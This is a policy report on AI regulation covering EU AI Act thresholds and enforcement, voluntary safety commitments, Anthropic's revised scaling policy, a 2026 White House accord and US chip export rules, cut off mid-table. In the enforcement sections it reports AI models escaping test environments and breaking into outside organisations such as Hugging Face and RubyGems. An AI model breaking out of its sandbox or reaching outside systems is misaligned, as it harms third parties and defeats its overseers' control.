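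The Act allows for the presumption being wrong in either direction. The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel that advises the AI Office. Its criteria include benchmark results and the number of business users. California's SB 53 includes no similar power. The Commission's power matters most for companies like DeepSeek, whose V3.2 model falls below both the EU's and California's thresholds. The Commission could designate a DeepSeek model offered in the EU, despite its low training compute, if it considered the model as capable as the leading ones.

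A developer whose model crosses the threshold can argue that the extra duties shouldn't apply to it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a planned model will cross it, and can include its arguments in the notice. If the Commission accepts them, the extra duties end when it tells the developer. If it rejects them, the duties count from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a developer that postpones its safety work while it waits for an answer risks having breached them.

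The developer of a systemic-risk model must test it with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce the risks the model poses across the EU, secure the model and its hardware, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Commission judges whether a company's measures are adequate, so a company can't lower the standard by editing its own policy, as it can under SB 53. The Washington think tank CSIS found in *Toward a Federal Framework* that EU rules cover more models and a wider set of harms than any American state law. For example, the EU counts large-scale manipulation and violations of rights as risks, with no minimum number of deaths.

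The Act also addresses one of Appenzeller's objections to thresholds, that a startup may not know how much training went into the open model it builds on. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the startup would have to use more than 10^25 operations to modify it. Few startups use close to that much when they fine-tune a model.

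### How many models cross the line

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, used Epoch AI's data to forecast how many models will pass the regulatory thresholds. They assumed that the computation available for AI would grow about fourfold a year, that 30% to 40% of it would go to training models for release, and that developers would keep dividing that share between large and small models as they had from 2017 to 2023. The table compares their forecast with the number of models in spring 2025. The count for 10^23 comes from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

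| Training compute | Models above it in spring 2025 | Forecast by Kumar and Manning |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 (the EU's guide for general-purpose models) | At least 324 | None |
| 10^25 (the EU's line for systemic risk) | About 30 | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165 |
| 10^26 (California's line) | 2 | 45 to 148 by the end of 2028, with a median of 81 |
| A tenth of the largest training run so far | Moves each year | 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028 |

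These numbers may differ from the number of models the Act covers. The EU has no authority over a model that its developer offers only in China, and some image and video generators may not count as general-purpose. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. On the other hand, Kumar and Manning left out models that other companies have modified heavily enough to count as new ones.

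Epoch AI forecast that around 30 models would be above the 10^26 line by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It counted only notable models and treated all versions built on one training run as a single model. The first model above the line in its data was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025.

Both forecasts extrapolate several years of rapid growth in training compute. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models stayed below 10^26 suggests that the forecasts may overstate how fast leading developers cross that threshold. The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 is probably less affected. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months.

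### The burden on smaller developers

Kumar and Manning estimate that training compute has historically grown four- to fivefold a year. If that continued, the largest training run of 2028 would use 64 to 125 times as much compute as the largest in 2025, but the EU's threshold would still be 10^25 operations. Many of the companies that had crossed it by then would be marginal developers, whose models don't change what the most capable AI can do. A well-funded startup can already reach the threshold. An H100 chip peaks at about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers normally use for training (Appenzeller's higher figure is for less precise arithmetic). Four thousand of them would do 10^25 operations in about 29 days at peak speed, though in practice the run would take a few months.

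If the required testing costs $2 million per model, that is 0.004% of annual revenue for a company with $50 billion in turnover, but 5% of the funds of a startup that has raised $40 million. Covering more startups does not reduce the leading companies' duties. But each year the cost would be serious for a larger share of the companies under the rules, and the AI Office would have to spread its staff over more of them. The complaint about small developers is therefore stronger against the EU AI Act than against SB 53.

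The right to contest gives a marginal developer some relief, since it can truthfully argue that its model is far behind the best. But the developer must still prepare the case and comply with the duties until the Commission agrees.

The Commission could instead raise the threshold, which doesn't require a new law. The Act obliges it to amend the threshold when technological developments make that necessary. By July 2025, France and Germany had pressed for a higher threshold to ease the load on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026 but hadn't committed to a change by April.

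There is a good argument for hesitating to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26. The change would exempt the startups, but also every Claude model between the current threshold and the new one, which may be most of the models Anthropic released in 2026. The EU would be knowingly repeating California's mistake. A higher threshold would be safe only if the Commission then used its power to individually designate capable models below it. Yet the internal note that set the priorities for 2026 listed work on the criteria for systemic risk among the tasks to postpone, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

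### The Code of Practice

The Act describes the duties in general terms, and the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns them into specific measures. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Following the code is one way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties and must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

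Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the code's signatories (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Meta refused to sign in 2025, objecting that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

For the year until August 2026, the AI Office treated companies that had signed the code of practice as acting in good faith, even if they hadn't yet carried out every commitment. The Commission also promised to trust signatories more, and warned other companies to expect more information requests and more detailed questions. Companies that don't sign must file a report on how they intend to comply, according to the European Commission.

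Refusing to sign doesn't seem to have had much consequence for Meta beyond this extra paperwork. The Commission is reportedly preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed. Meta has confirmed a similar break-in by one of its own models, but press reports of the planned investigations don't name Meta. One possible reason is that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents first, which made them more visible. Whatever the reason, a company deciding in December 2026 whether to sign would find little in Meta's experience to deter it from refusing.

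The code contains commitments that a company might otherwise drop. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, lists several that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted, including duties to reassess risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told her that checking whether companies keep these promises would be one way to prevent further incidents. He suggested that regulators could specify what they might demand, such as cutting a model's internet access until its developer fixes the problem.

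### Models withheld from Europe

A developer can avoid the Act by not offering a model in the EU. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, gave no rights to people or companies based there. Meta had begun withholding models that handle images as well as text from the EU in 2024, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. But its main dispute with European regulators at the time concerned data protection law, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models hadn't started. Meta was avoiding European law in general, so its decision is weak evidence of the AI Act's effect. If a company does withdraw a model because of the Act, it still offers the same model elsewhere, so the Act has changed the company's behavior without making the model any safer.

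On June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that blocked people who weren't US citizens, including Europeans, from using Anthropic's stronger models, Mythos and Fable, according to CSIS. Anthropic restricted access because of American law, not to comply with the AI Act or avoid it.

The AI Office also had to seek access to Mythos for months before Anthropic agreed in June, according to The Next Web. OpenAI had offered the Commission its newest model sooner, according to Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*. The Commission had no power to compel either company until August. Anthropic agreed about two months before refusing an evaluation would become an offence with its own fine, which is some evidence that the approaching rule had an effect. The evidence isn't strong, because OpenAI volunteered access under no greater pressure.

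### What the Commission can do

The AI Office can begin by demanding documents. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the developer to fix the problem. In extreme cases it can restrict the model's sale in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled. A developer may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding and then close the matter, as it often does in competition cases.

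The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the limit is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. If the company puts the chance of a maximum fine at 20%, the expected cost is $300 million. A model that earns a tenth of the company's revenue brings in about $96 million a week. If skipping a required assessment let the company release that model up to three weeks earlier, the added revenue would be less than the expected fine, but at four weeks it would be more. This leaves out the loss of the European market, which could cost far more than the fine.

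For the fastest-growing companies, the maximum fine is small relative to current revenue because it is based on the previous year's turnover. Anthropic took in $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If it earned at that rate all year, its 2025 turnover was $5.6 billion, and the maximum fine in 2026 would be $168 million. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged more than that per day. The limit would be higher for a fine imposed in 2027, which would be based on 2026 turnover. The third quarter of 2026 alone would add $510 million to it.

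The €15 million alternative matters only for companies with less than €500 million in annual turnover. For a startup with €10 million in turnover, a €15 million fine would equal a year and a half of revenue. The legal maximum is therefore harshest, relative to revenue, for the smallest developers, although the Commission has to keep fines proportionate and would be unlikely to go that far.

Enforcing these rules takes staff, and the unit that evaluates models had 36 when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission also has to consider the US response, since President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. Its record with the Digital Services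 Act, which regulates large online platforms, suggests that enforcement will start slowly. Christoph points out that the Commission opened several cases under that act within months but issued no fines in the first year.

### Can the Act reach a model still in testing?

The Commission sent its first requests for information within about five weeks of gaining its powers. It didn't name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said it had left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On security, the Commission asked whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of, Constantin (2026) reported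 in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

By mid-October the recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission also wanted to know whether the models had reached any organisation based in the EU.

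On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The companies may have a complete defence, because the Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development on a model before the developer places it on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a law researcher in Brussels, describes the Act as "product legislation", meaning that it regulates what companies put on sale. On this view, the Act doesn't cover a developer's tests of an unreleased model in its own laboratory, even if a test goes badly wrong. The remedies also seem to assume a product, since the Commission can't withdraw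 a model that was never on the market. Other laws, including those against hacking, would still apply.

The Commission told Soares that a developer's duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. The notification rule fits this reading, because a developer must report a model as soon as it knows the model will cross the threshold, which is usually before release. A duty to assess risks during development would also have little effect if the research exemption suspended it until release.

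People familiar with the case gave Bloomberg a narrower version of this argument, in which the breach could be a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would only have to claim that the Act requires a company to assess what its models might do in a cybersecurity test, not that the Act regulates the test itself. This is the more persuasive argument, but a court would still have to accept that the duty to assess risk exists before release.

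The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and these models did reach real companies. But that limit concerns trials that a developer deliberately runs outside the laboratory, so it probably doesn't apply to an escape. The exemption also ends when a model goes on the market. If OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol when that model took part in the Hugging Face break-in, the exemption would cover only the unreleased model that ran alongside it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company also places a model on the market if it uses the model for internal processes that are essential to a product it sells. A developer whose unreleased model already writes the code for its public service might therefore have already placed that model on the market.

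All of this is uncertain because the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. If the court adopted the companies' reading, the EU would have less authority than California over models before their release, since California's reporting duties extend to internal use.

The duty to report incidents is similarly unclear. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required this report but may not require reports of future incidents. This is better than the result in California, where the law required nothing. But OpenAI filed no formal report about an episode in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Commission confirmed this to Euractiv, which noted in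 *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Soares treats the report as required. If she is right, a leading developer missed a clear duty and had faced no penalty by early December.

The Commission may never get a ruling on the research exemption. OpenAI and Anthropic could offer commitments, such as stricter isolation of models during hacking tests, and the Commission could make them binding and close the cases. Both sides would have reason to prefer this to years in court. It would change how two leading developers run their tests, but the next company could still argue that the Act doesn't cover its tests.

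## Voluntary commitments by AI companies

The EU's Code of Practice is backed by the AI Act, but most other promises by AI companies are not backed by any law. Governments have collected three large sets of these promises. Sixteen companies made commitments to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024, 20 companies signed another set at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and six signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. Some companies have also made promises on their own initiative. The best known was Anthropic's promise to pause development if its safeguards did not keep up with its models, which it withdrew in February 2026.

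### What companies promised the White House in 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies followed in September, including Nvidia, IBM, Cohere and Stability AI, and Apple joined in July 2024. xAI and the Chinese developers never signed.

The companies promised to attack their own models in search of dangerous behavior (red-teaming), share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect their models' weights from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated images and audio, publish reports on what their models can and can't do, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

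Wang, Huang and colleagues made the first comprehensive check on these promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, presented at the 2025 AIES conference on AI, ethics and society. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three indicators: cybersecurity practices for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access.

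A company scored a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Press reports and leaks didn't count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. The whole team then settled the rest. Many of the disagreements arose because the commitments were vague. For example, it is hard to decide what would satisfy a promise to "advance privacy".

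The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest, at 13.3% (four of the 30 indicators). The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%.

These results weaken the simple claim that AI rules miss the developers that matter. The four highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and three of them build the world's most capable models. Any failure of the commitments to bind companies was worst among those that mattered least. Stability AI and Scale AI, which have far less influence on what the best AI can do, met 11 indicators each.

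The lowest scores were for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies got zero. Weights matter because a thief who copies them has the whole model and can remove its safeguards. But the average understates the leading developers' scores, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators. Several of the companies with zero hardly train models of their own, and Meta and Stability AI let anyone download the weights of their main models, so these companies had little to protect. A company may also keep quiet about its security because publishing the details would help an attacker. Still, only Anthropic mentioned a program to detect insider threats, and theft by a dishonest employee is one of the more obvious ways for weights to leak.

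### Promises that already suited the signers

A company can score well because a promise changed its behavior, or because it promised what it was already doing. Wang and colleagues lean toward the second explanation for the early signers. Those companies had slightly more time to publish evidence than later signers, but both groups had more than 15 months, so the researchers suspect that the early signers' business practices fitted the commitments better.

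The individual indicators support this. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues describe as "clearly incentivized by market forces", since a company that wants to sell a model has to tell customers what it can do. The eight companies whose models generate images or audio also scored well on labeling AI-generated content, averaging 83.9%, and six of them sit on the steering committee of the industry group that writes the main labeling standard.

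Companies scored much lower on promises that would invite scrutiny. They averaged 34.4% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. These agreements are the study's best sign that a promise led a company to take a risk, since government testers may find problems it would rather not hear about. But OpenAI and Anthropic may have signed them anyway to gain the government's expertise and goodwill.

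The low score for weight security fits the rival explanation poorly. Companies have strong commercial reasons to protect their weights, which may be their most valuable asset, so one would expect them to keep this promise. The explanation is probably that the study measures disclosure, and companies disclose what helps them sell their products.

Researchers can rarely use the published record to compare a company's conduct before and after it signed, or to compare signers with similar companies that didn't sign. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, about six months after making a commitment, what they have done differently because of it, but none of the 16 companies had to do so.

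### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The commitments at the AI Seoul Summit were more demanding on paper. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), each company had to choose its own thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain what it would do if a model reached them. It also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

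They also promised to publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic had already published a framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed within months. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four companies with one by September 2024. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had one a year later, and more than half of those frameworks were announced in 2025.

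The three leading developers already had the frameworks they promised in Seoul, but the promise probably pushed companies such as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to write frameworks they might otherwise have put off. The EU's approaching rules may also have pushed them, so it is difficult to credit Seoul with the whole increase.

By late 2025, eight of the 20 signers had not published the document they had promised. The eight included all three Chinese signers (MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI) and Mistral, Europe's best-known developer. Mistral has since signed the EU's code, so it may have to give the AI Office that document. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed in Seoul. No regulator or fellow signer penalized any of the eight, and the commitments gave nobody the power to do so.

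*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) then examined what the 12 published frameworks committed their companies to do. The researchers, who worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, drew 65 criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria covered how companies identify, measure and reduce risks, and who inside the company is responsible. The researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving a firm promise a higher score than a phrase like "we may consider".

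Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. These scores are low, but the benchmark was deliberately ambitious and drew on practices that the nuclear and aviation industries took decades to develop. A fairer comparison uses only what AI companies have already accepted. Stelling and colleagues combined the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion, which gave 54%. A company with the median score could therefore triple it by adopting commitments its competitors had already made.

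The table lists these scores next to those for the 2023 commitments. The two studies use different scales, so only the companies' rankings can be compared.

| Company | Score on the 2023 commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Score of its safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% (Google DeepMind) |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
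| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | No framework |

OpenAI and Anthropic lead in both columns. xAI is the exception among the most capable developers, with a framework that scored no better than Nvidia's. Stelling and colleagues also give the clearest example of a commitment that weakened under pressure. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability, and the final framework, published in August, contained no such thresholds. xAI may have removed them for other reasons, but a company that wanted to avoid its own rule would have done the same. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card (another name for a system card), although it had committed to sharing its test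 results.

The other frameworks were weakest on the promises that would burden companies most. Most of them used phrases like "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and didn't make clear who would decide. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they relied on words like "severe" without a way to measure them. Several judged their own risk against that of competitors, which would let the whole industry lower its standards together. Seven had nothing on internal audits.

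Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written frameworks, so a company with good practices but a vague framework would score badly, and one that broke a detailed promise could score well. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third. Neither point affects the finding about pauses. An outsider can't tell whether a company has broken a promise to "consider" stopping.

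### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, was much firmer. If a model reached a given level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place, called an AI Safety Level. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause both development and deployment, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

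The policy seems to have changed what Anthropic did while the safeguards were affordable. In May 2025 the company activated its third safety level, which included classifiers that screen users' questions and the model's answers for material on chemical and biological weapons. In its account of the policy's first two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with spurring this work and says the costs were reasonable. This is the company's judgment of itself, but the safeguards are real, and at least some competitors later adopted similar ones.

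On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which drops the unilateral commitment to pause. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company writes it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. The two differ most for the most powerful systems. For AI that could dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't cause a catastrophe by stealing the model. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, keep central logs of its AI development, test its models' behavior and publish the results.

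Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests no longer produced clear answers. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were out before the results came in. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and that some of the safeguards its higher levels would need were beyond any single company. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have kept its promise on paper by writing weak definitions for the higher levels, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

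Anthropic's central argument was that if one developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The argument that a pause by one developer would make the world less safe rests on a strong assumption about how competitors would respond, and nobody can check it in advance. Suppose three developers each add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, for a total of about 3%. If one of them pauses, the total falls to about 2%, so the pause makes the world less safe only if the combined risk from the other two then rises by more than half. This could happen if the company that paused had been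 doing safety research that the others relied on, or if its influence on governments had been holding them back. The more ordinary reason for dropping the promise is that a pause would have been very expensive for Anthropic and would have removed only part of the risk.

Anthropic's leading American rivals had made the same promise in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't control. If Anthropic had trusted that promise, it would have had much less reason to fear pausing alone. Its new policy includes commitments that apply if it can be confident that its competitors are taking similar steps, but it is hard to see how it could be confident of that without outside checks on all of them.

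Critics replied that Anthropic had broken its word. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely took this view, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. This raises the question of why other companies should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't.

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, so it broke no procedure. But it acknowledges in the policy that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while the others go ahead, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore dropped the promise before keeping it had put the company at a disadvantage. Semafor quoted a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Outsiders had valued the promise because it was meant to stop Anthropic from changing its mind.

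Such promises have some value, since Anthropic's old policy led to the safeguards of May 2025. The new policy also commits the company to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to have outside experts review the reports in some circumstances. These are real obligations, though mainly to disclose. They are also easy to change, and by May 26 Anthropic had issued three further versions of the policy. SB 53 did not prevent this, since it allows such rewrites and Anthropic covers that law in a separate document.

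Companies sometimes hold a model back without having made a specific promise to do so, but they can later reverse that decision. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that pacing progress sometimes meant not training a model at all.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On the day Altman spoke, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general). SpaceX's signature brought in xAI, which it owns and which had not signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed both the 2023 and Seoul commitments, did not sign the accord, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the others agreed to it.

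The accord was the idea of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, according to reporting by Semafor and Politico that Stan (2026) summarizes in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. He had discussed it with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner the week before, and then sent a draft to the other executives. Meta had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice a year earlier, which is a reason to doubt that an accord he drafted requires much of the companies.

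*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to. They would monitor their models during training and deployment, including for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and ensure the models didn't break into other systems. An internal team would check that this monitoring worked, and an outside auditor would assess it independently. A committee of the company's board would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems. The commitment on break-ins was a response to that summer's escapes from test environments.

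The companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The internal checks may be newer, since seven of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined didn't provide for internal audits.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3 the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

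| Date | What each company agreed to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its size and powers |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor | When the auditor must finish |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the controls must all be working |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the standards must be |
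| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Whether the meeting must happen, since the companies only "aim" to hold it |

The accord prescribes no consequence for a company that misses a deadline. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which safety advocates consider very different from enforceable, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). The White House could criticize the company or favor its competitors for government work, but it has not said it would do either.

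That may be enough to make the companies meet the dates. Suppose Halden, the imaginary company with $5 billion in revenue, had signed. Hiring an auditor would cost it $4 million, and delaying a model to fix what the auditor finds would cost $30 million. Halden thinks skipping either one would bring a 5% chance of losing its government contract, worth $200 million in profit, for an expected loss of $10 million. It would therefore hire the auditor, but it would delay the model only if it put the chance of losing the contract above 15%.

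The December 2026 and January 2027 deadlines apply to the easier steps. The accord also asks companies to fix the problems their auditors find, which is harder, but sets no deadline for doing so. All six signers could therefore meet every deadline, and the public would still not know whether the accord had changed how they build models.

A broken promise could have legal consequences even though the accord has none. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) argues that a Federal Trade Commission investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies could turn their voluntary safety statements into evidence under consumer-protection law. The agency could more easily pursue a company that announced an auditor and never hired one than a company that hired one and ignored the findings, because in the second case it would have to prove that the company had misled its customers.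 Brinsa, a consultant, is describing what the agency could do, and on the day of the signing Trump promised that the government wouldn't limit AI development.

The accord's steps could also one day become law, as safety frameworks did. Outside audits, which California's legislators cut from SB 53, could follow. Stelling and colleagues point out that when one company accepts a commitment, the claim that it is impractical becomes weaker. Six of the largest AI companies have now agreed to outside audits, which will make it harder for them to argue against a law requiring them.

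## Export licences for AI chips

DeepSeek falls below California's compute threshold and never signed the commitments that companies made in Seoul. American rules reach it mainly through its suppliers. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. The aim is to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can use to develop and run frontier models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The controls therefore target developers that matter, such as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek, but the legal duty falls on the companies that sell them chips or, since November 2026, computing power.

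### How a licence works

The seller, such as Nvidia or AMD, applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a licence. BIS is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, and it decides together with other departments. American law also covers chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so Nvidia needs a licence even for a chip that goes straight from Taiwan to China.

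Whether a chip needs a licence depends mostly on its total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Multiplying by the bits makes scores comparable across number sizes, because a chip can usually do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

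Whether an advanced chip needs an export licence depends on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the chip is delivered. Selling one to Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore requires a licence, just as selling one to Alibaba in China does.

BIS reviews some applications under a presumption of denial, which is close to a ban in practice because it refuses unless the applicant makes an exceptional case. It reviews others case by case, with no default answer. A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) in January moved some chips for China from the presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth (how fast it moves data to and from memory) is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are too powerful.

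The seller must certify that exports won't delay orders from American customers or use factory capacity that those customers need. In total, it can't ship more than half as many of the chips to China as it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. The US government also takes up to 25% of the revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*.

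These terms apply only to chips shipped from the United States to buyers in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same H200s for a data center it owns in Malaysia, BIS still presumes denial.

### Each limit and the chip below it

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, which had the same processors with slower links.

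The slower links were a handicap, because a large training run spreads its work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But engineers could partly compensate. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. V3 is weak evidence that controls can't work, because the first version of the rule allowed Nvidia to sell DeepSeek those chips.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test, which brought the A800 and H800 under the rule, and added a test of performance per unit of chip area. It also created a lower tier that started at a TPP of 2,400 for most data center chips. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368. The H20 was less than a sixth as fast as the H100 on paper, but it had more memory and higher memory bandwidth, which made it useful for running a finished model.

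In April 2025 the Trump administration also halted exports of the H20, then reversed the decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

| Date | Change in the US rules | Best Nvidia chip open to buyers in China |
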